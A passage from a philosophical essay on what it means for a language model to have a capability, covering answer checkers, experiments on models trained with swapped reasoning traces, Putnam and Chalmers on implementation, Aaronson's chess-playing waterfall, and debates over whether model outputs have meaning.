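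Wang acknowledges that string comparison is not enough for all scoring. The score can come from a weighted list of criteria, another language model, a human judge or a program that checks against known answers. The theory uses only the resulting number, so any interpretation by the judge happens outside the theory.

### Programs that check answers

A program that checks answers by applying rules can handle answers that nobody listed in advance, but it still depends on an interpretation, which a programmer has written into the code. A chess program, for example, keeps a record of the board and checks whether a move such as "Nf3" is legal. To do so, it has to treat "N" as a knight and "f3" as a square. German players write the same move as "Sf3", because their word for a knight is *Springer*, and a program written only for English notation would reject it. Interpretation is easier in chess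 than in geography, because chess notation only has to refer to the game's pieces and squares.

A checker usually tests a computer program by running it. If the task is to sort a list, the checker might give the program the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and see whether it returns 1, 2 and 3. Two programs with no lines in common can both pass, so the checker groups texts by what they do, much as a meaning class groups numerals by the number they stand for. A few tests don't cover everything the customer asked for. For example, a program that always returned 1, 2 and 3 would pass this one. Badly chosen tests can also reject correct programs.

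Lean is a stronger example for the sceptic. Mathematicians use this language to write statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel only applies rules to symbols, so "Produce a proof that Lean accepts for this statement" is a formal task, like closing brackets. Succeeding at it can be very difficult and valuable.

People usually want a proof of a theorem first stated in words, and Lean's kernel can't check that the formal statement matches it. Subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is provable. Anyone who read that as the ordinary claim about two minus three would take a valid proof as support for something false. A mistake in the assumptions can be worse. If a statement assumes that n is both greater and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. A second mathematician could write another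 formal version and prove the two equivalent, but this would only compare formal statements, so somebody would still have to read the original theorem.

The same gap can appear in checkers for much easier mathematics. Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school problems, and a program that checks a written solution line by line. The program confirms that each line uses the quantities it should, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last line defines the quantity in the question. It does not check which operation combines two quantities, so a solution that multiplies where it should add can pass as valid and still end with the wrong answer.

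### Models trained on the wrong reasoning

The best evidence for a formal description comes from the text that many models write before their answer, called a *chain of thought* or a *reasoning trace*. People often read this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Semantics* whether that reading explains why traces help.

Researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps one list of cells to explore and another of cells it has finished with. Each step in the trace gave a cell's coordinates, its distance from the start along the path searched and an estimate of the distance left, so the researchers could write a program that replayed a trace and marked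 it invalid at the first illegal step.

They then trained other models on *swapped* traces. The mazes and the correct paths stayed the same, but each maze came with a different maze's trace. Every model trained on 500,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each model produced a legal path to the goal. Mazes made with Wilson's algorithm have no loops, while the other two kinds can have them.

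| Training mazes | Training trace | Wilson mazes | Drunkard's Walk mazes | Searchformer-style mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | correct | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | swapped | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces, yet they did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces. Further training that rewarded correct paths widened the gap on Wilson mazes, where the swapped-trace model reached 99.5% accuracy and the correct-trace model 89.6%. The model trained on correct traces of Searchformer-style mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on such mazes after the same kind of training, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

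In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion swapped approached 100%. The researchers suggest that the traces help because their form is consistent, whether or not they are correct. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for question answering, where models trained on incorrect traces outperformed those trained on correct ones. The paper limits its claim to whether users can rely on the meaning of a trace, and excludes messages that a model sends to outside tools, which the tool must be able to interpret.

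The form of a trace's tokens helps explain why the trace improved the answer in these mazes better than its meaning does. It is wrong to explain the improvement by saying that the trace describes a search of the maze being solved. But the capability itself still involves meaning. The researchers counted a path as correct if it led to the goal without crossing a wall, which they could determine only by treating its tokens as moves in a particular maze. They also had to interpret a trace to know that it belonged to the wrong maze.

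There are two reasons to be careful about the result itself. When the model trained on correct Wilson traces solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, so valid traces and correct solutions were closely connected in that case. The low score without traces may also depend on the amount of training data. In *Beyond A* (2024), which introduced the Searchformer models, models without traces did far worse on small training sets but caught up with the weakest of the trace-trained models when the training set was large enough.

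Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on ordinary text. After training on paths alone, it solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes, compared with 100.0% after correct traces and 98.0% after swapped ones. On mazes made by depth-first search, which none of the three versions had trained on, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Swapped traces therefore gave no advantage over having no trace, while correct traces gave a large one on the unfamiliar mazes. The researchers present these preliminary results as consistent with their main finding, because the model trained on swapped traces far outperformed the original Qwen3-8B, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But training on paths alone is the fairer comparison, and it counts against that finding. They also note that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, so that it needed only to learn the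 answer format.

The study by Puduppully and colleagues, which shares two authors with the maze study, gives a further reason for doubt. They trained small models on iGSM problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder ones. At 20 operations, the model trained on correct traces answered 83.3% of problems correctly. The model trained with unrelated traces swapped in scored 16.5%, no better than the 18.0% scored by the model trained without traces. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

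When the researchers shuffled the tokens in roughly the first tenth of each training trace's sentences, the resulting model scored 83.9% at 20 operations, although none of its traces passed the checker. The shuffled part still contained the right names and values, and the rest of the trace was intact. This fits the proposal in *State over Tokens* (2025) to distinguish the tokens of a trace from the English text a reader sees in them. The token function starts afresh for every new token, so the tokens already produced can carry an unfinished calculation from one run to the next. A partly shuffled trace could still do this, but it is harder to see how a trace of another maze could.

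*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports a similar division for arithmetic and related problems. Removing every token that was not a number or a symbol, including the English words, made little difference to accuracy, and the paper concludes that a trace mainly stores intermediate results. Describing the tokens this way still requires interpreting some of them as numerals, because the intermediate results are numbers.

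## Why an interpretation must be constrained

If a program can add only under an interpretation of its output, then whether it can add depends on which interpretations are allowed. If any interpretation were allowed, a machine that always displays "7" could add, because "7" could stand for 57 after one question and 61 after the next. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used interpretations almost as loose as this to argue that almost any object runs almost any program. They were attacking the theory that having a mind means running the right program, but the replies to them also help show which interpretations a capability claim can use.

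### A rock that runs a program

Putnam's argument appears in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through it step by step. It concerns *finite-state automata*, which are abstract machines with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. He argues as follows that any object, such as a rock, runs this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07:

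1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals, and let s₁ to s₇ be the sets of physical states that the rock passes through in each. By step 1, these sets do not overlap.
3. Let a be the condition of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let b be the condition of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
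4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

To get a different automaton, we only have to change the grouping in step 3. Putnam concludes that every ordinary object exposed to its surroundings runs every finite automaton.

Searle made a similar claim in less detail. In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He repeated the argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He also concluded that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass, so an object computes only relative to somebody who assigns these symbols to its states. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thought computation would still depend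 on an observer.

### Inputs that did not occur

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a *trace*, the record of one run. To run an automaton, an object must also be one that would go from state a to state b however it had reached a. The rock fails this test because a slightly different environment could have put it in a different state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a simple example. A rock warms by one degree at a time in the morning sun, and we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock then seems to switch between two states by a rule, but in the evening it might cool from the same starting temperature instead.

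The object must also fit the rules for states it never entered. If the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, some possible state of the rock must correspond to C, and a rock in that state would have to move to one that corresponds to D. Putnam's grouping covers only the states that occurred between 12:00 and 12:07.

Chalmers then shows that any object with a clock and a dial meets these requirements for running every automaton that takes no input. The clock moves reliably through a series of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. We can match one dial setting to the run that occurred, and use the other settings for runs starting from states that the first run missed. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. When an automaton has inputs, its next state can depend on the input as well as the current state. An object that runs it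 must be built so that it would respond correctly to any input, including those it never receives.

An object's inputs and outputs do not determine what happens inside it. Chalmers compares a device that always outputs zero with one that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the simple device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it runs the prime-testing automaton under the definition he has given up to that point. He finds this implausible, so he also requires separate parts of the object to correspond to separate parts of the abstract machine. This requirement matters for a theory of minds, but much less for a claim about which questions a program can answer, since the two devices give the same outputs.

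Putnam accepts that we can't map inputs and outputs as freely as internal states, because our purposes restrict the mapping. Chalmers also says that there will be further restrictions on inputs and outputs, but doesn't specify them. Both philosophers pass over these restrictions quickly, but they matter for capability claims because anyone testing a language model has to interpret its inputs and outputs, which are the questions and answers.

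The distinction between a trace and a disposition also applies to testing. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton as it runs a program. A completed test is also a limited record, such as 100 questions with 100 answers. An interpretation can fit every answer in that record and still give no basis for predicting how the model would answer question 101.

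### A gate with two readings

More than one interpretation can hold for every possible input. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe the reverse of Shagrir's gate. Its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high, so it computes AND if high means 1 and OR if high means 0. Both interpretations hold for all four possible pairs of inputs, so Chalmers's requirement about inputs that did not occur doesn't rule out either. Fresco and colleagues conclude that there may be no fact about which function the gate computes. Egan disagrees in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, saying that nothing is indeterminate once we have specified how a gate responds to each voltage. That is true of the gate's behaviour, but to test whether it computes AND, we still have to know what a high voltage stands for.

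This indeterminacy is much narrower than Putnam's. There are sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. If high must mean the same thing on all three wires, the gate can be interpreted as computing only two of them. If its meaning can differ between wires, the gate can be interpreted as computing eight. If the meaning of the output can also change from one pair of inputs to the next, the gate can be interpreted as computing all sixteen, including those that ignore both inputs. Fresco and colleagues allow only consistent labels, which rules out the last option. They add that the physical description is not a free choice either, because it is a scientific hypothesis about the device.

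Some devices compute the same function whether high voltage is read as 1 or as 0. For example, a device that swaps high and low always computes NOT, and a three-input device that outputs the majority voltage always computes the majority function.

The gate example therefore casts doubt on the claim that a device computes AND rather than OR regardless of any convention. But whether it computes AND when high means 1 doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Chalmers likewise argues that an observer of any computer can choose among several descriptions of it, but not whether a given description fits.

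One could avoid choosing an interpretation by identifying the function with the voltages themselves, as Dewhurst proposes. Fresco and colleagues object that an AND gate working between 0 and 10 volts would then compute a different function from one working between 50 and 100 volts. Under a similar rule, two language models with different tokenizers could never share a capability.

### When the translator plays the chess

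In 2011, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed another example in this debate, a waterfall that plays chess. Take n possible starting states of the water, s₁ to sₙ. The laws of physics carry each one to a different final state, t₁ to tₙ. For any rearrangement σ of the numbers from 1 to n, we can label each starting state sᵢ with i and its final state tᵢ with σ(i). Under these labels, the waterfall computes σ, which could encode a way of choosing chess moves.

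Unlike Putnam's rock, the waterfall would respond correctly even to starting states that never occurred, as long as they were among the n we labelled. Aaronson therefore asks how we would use it to play chess. We would have to turn a position into a starting state, let the water fall, and turn the final state back into a move. To know which labels produce a good move, we would almost certainly have to work out the move ourselves.

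Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good program that uses similar time and memory and doesn't consult it. If he is right, the ability to play chess belongs to the translator, and the waterfall contributes nothing.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a similar difficulty. Researchers compare two problems by asking whether a method for solving the second would help solve the first. The comparison is uninformative if the program that translates between them is powerful enough to solve the first problem by itself. When researchers compare problems that computers can solve fairly quickly, they therefore restrict that program, for instance to a very small memory. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if translating between them takes less computing power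 than solving the problems.

A simpler case shows why the other requirements are not enough. Suppose a program returns whatever we type, so that "23 + 34" produces "23 + 34". That expression stands for 57 in ordinary notation, which mathematicians agreed on long before the test. The program therefore meets Cummins's condition for addition for every sum. Yet nobody would say that it can add, because whoever reads the output still has to do the addition.

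Limiting the translator's computing time isn't enough for a task this easy, since almost any translator has time to add two small numbers. A more useful check is to give the translator the question without the program's output. If it does as well as before, the output contributed nothing. This check applies Aaronson's idea to scoring, and is useful whenever the translator is a capable program, such as a language model that might supply an answer the tested model never gave.

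### One hundred guesses

The same problem can arise in an ordinary test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions by choosing at random among A, B, C and D. On average it gets 25 right. Now suppose that after the test, someone writes a decoding table with a separate entry for each question:

| Question | Model's output | Correct answer | Entry in the decoding table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D | here "B" means D |
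| 2 | B | A | here "B" means A |
| 3 | C | C | here "C" means C |

With the table extended to all 100 questions, the model scores 100 per cent, and it would have done so whatever it had answered, even "A" every time. Specifying one of four letters takes 2 bits, so the whole table takes 200 bits, the same as an answer key for the 100 questions. The correct answers came from the table, just as the good chess moves came from the person who labelled the waterfall.

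Choosing one fixed relabelling of the letters for the whole test supplies far less information than choosing a new one for each question. There are 24 ways to rearrange four letters, so the single choice takes less than 5 bits. For any given question, six of the 24 turn the model's letter into the correct one, so any model's scores under the 24 relabellings average exactly 25%.

Someone who tries all 24 relabellings and keeps the best score will still gain a little by luck. Under each relabelling, the guesser's score follows a binomial distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation √(100 × ¼ × ¾), or about 4.3. The chance that it reaches 40 is about 0.0007, so the chance that any of the 24 scores reaches 40 is at most 24 times that, or under 2 per cent. The best score will usually be in the low thirties.

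In an intermediate case, someone chooses a new relabelling of the answer letters for every two questions. One relabelling can correct both answers unless they conflict, which happens when the model gave the same letter twice but the correct letters differ, or gave different letters but the correct letter is the same. If the model's letters and the correct letters are all random among four options, the probability of a conflict is 2 × ¼ × ¾ = ⅜. When there is a conflict, the relabelling can make only one answer right, so the average score is 1.625 out of 2.

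| How often the relabelling can change | Guesser's score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never, with the ordinary letters | 25 on average |
| Never, with the best of 24 chosen afterwards | usually low thirties |
| Every two questions | about 81 on average |
| Every question | always 100 |

We can check whether a relabelling works only by luck by trying it on new questions. If we find the best relabelling on the first 100 questions and apply it to another 100, a model that guesses at random drops back to an average of 25 correct. But suppose a model always gives the letter after the correct one, and gives A when the answer is D. It scores zero under the ordinary reading and 100 under a relabelling that reverses the shift, and it would do the same on new questions. This model must have some way of getting the correct answers, even though a person who took its letters at face value would be wrong every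 time.

### Which constraints survive

These cases suggest five constraints on the interpretation behind a capability claim. Two have direct arguments in the literature. The other three are inferences from the examples, although philosophers have defended something close to one of them.

| Constraint | What goes wrong without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| It is valid for unseen inputs | A rock runs any program for seven minutes | Chalmers argues for this |
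| It is cheap relative to the task | A waterfall plays chess | Aaronson argues for this, relying on a conjecture |
| It is the same for all items | A guesser scores 100 per cent | An inference, close to the consistent labels that Fresco and colleagues require |
| It is fixed in advance | The best of 24 relabellings adds several marks | An inference from the statistics of guessing |
| It is publicly shared | A gate passes tests of both AND and OR | An inference from the gate |

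"The same for all items" applies to the rule, not to what each letter stands for. In a multiple-choice test, "B" might stand for Warsaw in one question and 57 in the next. This is acceptable because the same rule covers both cases: look at what is printed beside the B. Chalmers considers a related clause for physical systems, which requires one uniform mechanism behind each change of state, but he leaves the details open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Millhouse to prefer mappings that a short program can produce. That would count against the fitted table, which needs another entry for every new question, while relabelling the answer letters takes only four entries for a test of any length.

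An interpretation is "fixed in advance" if the tester chooses it before seeing the answers it will be used to score. A tester who notices that a model's letters are all one place too late in the alphabet can check whether this holds on new questions. If there are no new questions, the tester should at least report how many relabellings they tried.

Only the public-sharing constraint can settle whether the gate should be read as AND or OR. Both readings meet the other four constraints because they are fixed in advance, the same throughout, easy to compute and valid for every input. Once someone has confirmed the pattern, the shifted reading of the model whose letters are one place too late also meets those four. A tester could truthfully report that the model answers correctly in a shifted code, but anyone told only that it can answer the questions will expect "B" to mean answer B.

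## Whose meaning counts: the model's, the user's or the evaluator's

A publicly shared interpretation belongs to people. "Warsaw" stands for a city because English speakers use it that way, and an evaluator who marks "Warsaw" as correct relies on their usage. It may seem to follow that the model uses the word in the same way, so that anyone who says it can name capitals has already said that it understands some geography. But these are two claims:

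- To state or test the capability, somebody has to read the text as meaningful.
- The model itself means something by the text, or understands it.

A system's capability can depend on how its inputs and outputs are interpreted even if the system itself means nothing by them. A pocket calculator adds only under an interpretation of its buttons and display, yet hardly anyone thinks it means anything by "57". Its makers and users supply the interpretation, and that is enough to make its answers right or wrong.

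Some capabilities involve the second claim, because whether a speaker has them depends partly on the speaker's state of mind. A program with an out-of-date list could give the wrong capital of Poland, but to lie about the capital it would have to intend to deceive someone. "M can lie" is therefore partly a claim about what M intends. "M can answer geography questions" doesn't seem to be a claim about intentions, although some philosophers think it is.

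### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs have no meaning, because a speaker's intentions help to determine what her words mean and language models lack the necessary intentions.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant what Sita intended, even though all her listeners understood it differently.

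They extend the point to words that don't seem ambiguous. The same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, so something has to determine which one a speaker is using. The speaker's intention can do this even if it isn't conscious, as long as her thought about one thing rather than another explains the words she produces.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even these implicit intentions. One reason they give is that training only teaches a model to predict tokens. Another is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, in either sense of the word. This second reason is weak because, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, a transformer, the standard type of language model, replaces each word's initial vector with one that depends on the surrounding text. "Bat" therefore gets a different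 vector in a cricket report than in an article about caves. Whether such a difference could amount to an intention is a separate question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model can't literally answer a geography question, because answering involves saying something. On their view, users pretend that a competent speaker wrote the output, and so give it *ersatz* meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge in this way. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot replies that a bat can, the reader will sensibly take "bat" to mean the animal, since a reply about sports equipment would be irrelevant and obviously false. Evaluators can still claim that the model reliably produces strings that are true answers to geography questions when people read them as English, and most evaluators don't need a stronger claim.

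An evaluator shouldn't interpret outputs as generously as a user does. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is "Atlanta" for the American state and "Tbilisi" for the country. Someone who chooses whichever Georgia makes the output true gives the model two chances to be right. If the model has no intentions, it can't have meant either Georgia, but the person who asked the question usually meant one of them. An evaluator should therefore decide which Georgia a test question is about before seeing the answer, and should make that clear in the question. In ordinary use, the user's meaning matters more than the evaluator's. The answer "Atlanta" doesn't help someone planning a trip to the Caucasus, even if it would have been marked correct in the test.

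### Learning from text alone

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a similar conclusion by considering what language models learn from. In their thought experiment, which Iwan Williams retells in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and replies in place of one islander. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never been able to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on the form of language is in the same position.

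Bender and Koller's argument is about understanding. If the remaining islander asks for the capital of Poland and the octopus sends back "Warsaw", the islander has received a correct answer, whether or not the octopus understands it. The argument gives some reason to expect the octopus to have trouble with questions unlike any it has overheard, but an evaluator can check that by asking such questions.

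Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that words can refer to things even when the speaker knows almost nothing about them. In one of their examples, as adapted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy has said something false about Peano, even though her only belief about him is mistaken. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "Peano" refers to him when Lucy uses it because she learned the name from a community that uses it for him. A language model's training text comes from the same community, so they think the model's words can refer in the same way.

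Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that picking up a word is not enough to refer with it, because the speaker must also intend to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke, whose theory of names inspired this approach. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it.

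Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same parameters as one trained on English. This suggests that the parameters alone don't determine what the words mean. But Mandelkern and Linzen can accept that, because on their view the meaning comes from the community.

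Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think this account works at most for names and for terms like "water". It doesn't explain what "here" refers to in a model's output, since a model doesn't occupy a place in the way a speaker does. They also doubt that words refer at all, since they think it is people who refer, by using words. But they still want to judge outputs as true or false. They fear that if "Peano" in a model's biography of him referred to nobody, the biography's mistakes would be false only relative to a particular user's interpretation. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be *about* the same things as if a person had written it, even though the model doesn't refer to them.

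The danger of a contest between interpreters seems smaller than has been suggested. A calculator that displays "56" for 23 + 34 is wrong, even though the calculator doesn't refer to anything. To avoid the contest, we only need an interpretation that is fixed in advance and publicly shared. English provides one for the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna", whatever produced it.

Geography is an easy case for Mandelkern and Linzen because so many of the answers are names. On their view, "Warsaw" in a model's output refers to Warsaw, so the answer is literally true or false, whoever reads it. On Baggio and Murphy's proposal, the output is at least about Warsaw, so we can still judge it. Their example of "here" matters when a user asks, "What is the nearest city to here?", because the correct answer depends on where the user is.

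Grindrod argues that a model's words can have meaning even if the model has no mental states. He adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between *producers* of a name, who deal directly with the thing it names, and *consumers*, who rely on information from producers to use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a naming practice, but Grindrod considers a version of the account without that requirement. If this version is right, a model's answer about Warsaw can be meaningful even if the model doesn't mean anything by it in the way Sita meant something by "bat".

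### From answering to understanding

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the second claim in its fullest form. They begin with something they think anyone can observe. If we ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and tells us that it is Paris. They then add a series of connections:

1. Whatever answers many different questions on a topic, reliably and correctly, has knowledge of that topic.
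2. Anything that knows things also believes them.
3. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
4. Anything with intentions has goals.

In "Going Whole Hog", Cappelen and Dever take "the model can answer geography questions" to be literally true, and infer from it that the model has knowledge, beliefs and intentions. They think the connections between answering questions and having these mental states are reasonable, but don't claim that they are true by definition. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

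This would take us from a capability to understanding, but "answers" is ambiguous. If it means producing strings that are correct replies when people read them as English, the first connection is doubtful. A calculator reliably gives correct replies to many kinds of arithmetic questions, and few people would say that it knows arithmetic. If "answers" means saying something in response to a question one has understood, the connections are much more plausible. But a high score on a geography test doesn't show that a model answers questions in this sense, because the score only shows which strings it produced. Cappelen and Dever would probably reply that we can observe understanding in a conversation, as we do with other people, without a theory of it.

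Cappelen and Dever are right to reject sceptics' common objection that a language model is just autocomplete. They point out that a van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is only that. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a similar mistake, the *redescription fallacy*, which is to infer that predicting tokens is all a model does because developers first trained it to predict tokens. They object that this inference ignores later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

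An evaluator can count how many capitals a model gets right without settling the dispute over whether it understands the questions, because the count will be the same either way.

### What training selects

People who agree about what "Warsaw" means can still disagree about whether a model succeeds by producing it. Williams proposes using the model's training history to settle this. Under his rule, a model's task depends on which feature of its outputs caused training to reinforce them.

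In pretraining, that feature is the probability of the next token, whether or not the text is true. Williams contrasts this with training on human feedback, where people might rate responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a false answer can lose to a true one *because* it is false. Williams concludes that a model's task after pretraining alone is to predict text, but after human feedback it can be to give true answers. If Poland had just moved its capital, answering "Warsaw" would be a success at the first task and a failure at the second.

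On this view, neither the user nor the evaluator chooses the success condition, so it doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Other philosophers have similarly used training history to argue that only models with later training can refer to things in the world. Some objections to their arguments also bear on Williams.

Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal stage of training decided whether a model's states had meaning. Most of a model's impressive performance comes from pretraining, and GPT-3 beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks without being fine-tuned itself. The objection has less force against an account of tasks, because a small step in making something can determine what it does, as cutting a key's teeth determines which lock it opens.

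Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) raises a different problem. Suppose developers fine-tune a copy of a model that already performs so well that the copy's parameters don't change. The original and the copy are identical, yet only the copy would count as understanding language. If people then shared further copies of both, some would understand language and others wouldn't, though nobody could tell them apart, which Søgaard finds absurd.

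If we apply his example to Williams's account, the two models have different tasks. That isn't obviously absurd, because history often makes this kind of difference, as when a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money. But it would be absurd to say that the models had different capabilities. They would give the same answers to every question, so under Harding and Sharadin's definition either both can name capitals or neither can. We may be able to learn what a model is for from its training history, but that history isn't enough by itself to establish what the model can do.

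A model's history may not even establish a single purpose for it. Søgaard notes that the "proper function" of a language model is ambiguous, because developers train models to predict tokens but also select them for their capabilities. For example, a developer might pretrain ten models, keep the one that does best on a geography test and delete the rest. Whether the answers are true then affects which model the developer keeps, even though the training algorithm never checked this.

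Grindrod reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that examples in a prompt can also give a model a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next token. If they are right, a model that has only been pretrained could have different tasks in different conversations.

### Measuring a change in the answers

Williams's account has a practical consequence for experiments. Williams applies the account to a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues asked whether two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, use internal information about where places are. The researchers first trained a *probe*, a separate program that estimated a city's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. They then altered this activity to fit the city's real coordinates better or worse, and had the model complete a sentence saying which country the city was in. Worsening the fit made the model much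 less accurate, while improving it helped only a little. The researchers suggest this may be because the model was already close to its best.

Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were geographically true. Williams would have scored them by their probability instead, because neither model had received human feedback.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose 70% of the writers on a forum complete "The capital of Turkey is" with "Istanbul", and 30% with the correct answer, "Ankara". A model predicts these proportions exactly until a researcher alters its internal activity.

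| | Probability of "Istanbul" | Probability of "Ankara" | Average loss on the forum's text | Chance of a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 30% |
| After | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 60% |

The loss is the earlier measure of prediction, applied to the last word of the sentence, and a lower loss is better. The alteration helped by Chen and colleagues' standard, because a true answer is now twice as likely, but it did harm by Williams's standard.

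In the actual study, the choice of measure may have made little difference, because most people who write which country Tokyo is in will write "Japan". Williams's second criticism seems more serious. Chen and colleagues altered only how well the activity matched the map. The models might have relied instead on which place names tend to occur together in text, a pattern that partly follows the map because people often mention neighbouring cities together. To find out which structure the models used, researchers would have to alter the activity's match to each one separately and compare the effects.

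The objection about scoring also depends on what the researchers want to know. Williams needs to identify a model's task because he is asking what its internal states represent. Someone who claims only that GPT-Neo can name the country a city is in has already defined success as giving a true answer. GPT-Neo's training history might help explain its failures, but they would still count against the claim.

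### Choosing the task

Jacqueline Harding, one of the philosophers behind the definition of capability used here, takes a more permissive view. In a 2023 paper on representation in language models, she proposes testing whether a model uses some internal information by altering it and seeing whether performance gets worse. Williams notes that this is close to his own method, except that Harding is willing to stipulate the task rather than look for one that the model has independently of human interpretation.

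Stipulating how to interpret a model's outputs works well for capability claims. A travel company can test whether a model names the right country, and a researcher studying prediction can test whether the same model matches what people write. Neither has to show that the other chose the wrong task. Similarly, a person can find out whether a screwdriver opens a tin of paint by trying it, even if nobody designed it to do that.

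An evaluator who defines a task does not control whether a model passes it. If the evaluator has decided that "Tbilisi" is the right answer to a question, a model that produces "Atlanta" has failed. This failure does not show that the model has malfunctioned. A model that has only been pretrained may be working as its developers intended when it continues a badly informed forum post with "Istanbul", even though it fails a test of geography.

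A pragmatist about attribution goes further than Harding and says what we should attribute to a model, including what its states or outputs mean, depends on our purposes. Egan's view that everyday content is a gloss is similar. Søgaard reports her objection to Nicholas Shea, whose theory Williams builds on. Shea says a correspondence between a system and the world gives the system content if it explains the system's success in the right way. Egan replies that choosing the right explanation seems to involve a preference for simplicity, and she finds it hard to see how such a practical consideration could determine what a system really represents.

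Hattiangadi and Schoubye are also pragmatic about how to read outputs. They recommend the interpretation from which we can expect to learn most, but they treat it as a useful pretence. They say that Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book used much the same principle to argue that AI systems' outputs really are meaningful. So people can agree that an interpretation is useful and still disagree about whether it is true. When assessing a capability claim, a task's usefulness is a good reason to test a model on it, but usefulness should not decide which answers pass, as the example of Georgia shows.

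### When a program gives the reward

Later training can also use rewards for correct answers instead of human feedback, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, and a program can check those answers. Williams doesn't discuss automatic checks, so applying his account to them is an inference.

Let A(x) again be the set of accepted answers to question x. The simplest reward for an output y is

R(x, y) = 1 if y is in A(x), and 0 otherwise

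On a strict reading of Williams's rule, training reinforces an output only because it is in A(x). If the answer key mistakenly lists "56" for 23 + 34, training will favour "56". If it leaves out "fifty-seven", training will discourage a correct answer. The model's task would then be to produce strings that the program accepts, which is a formal task like predicting the next token.

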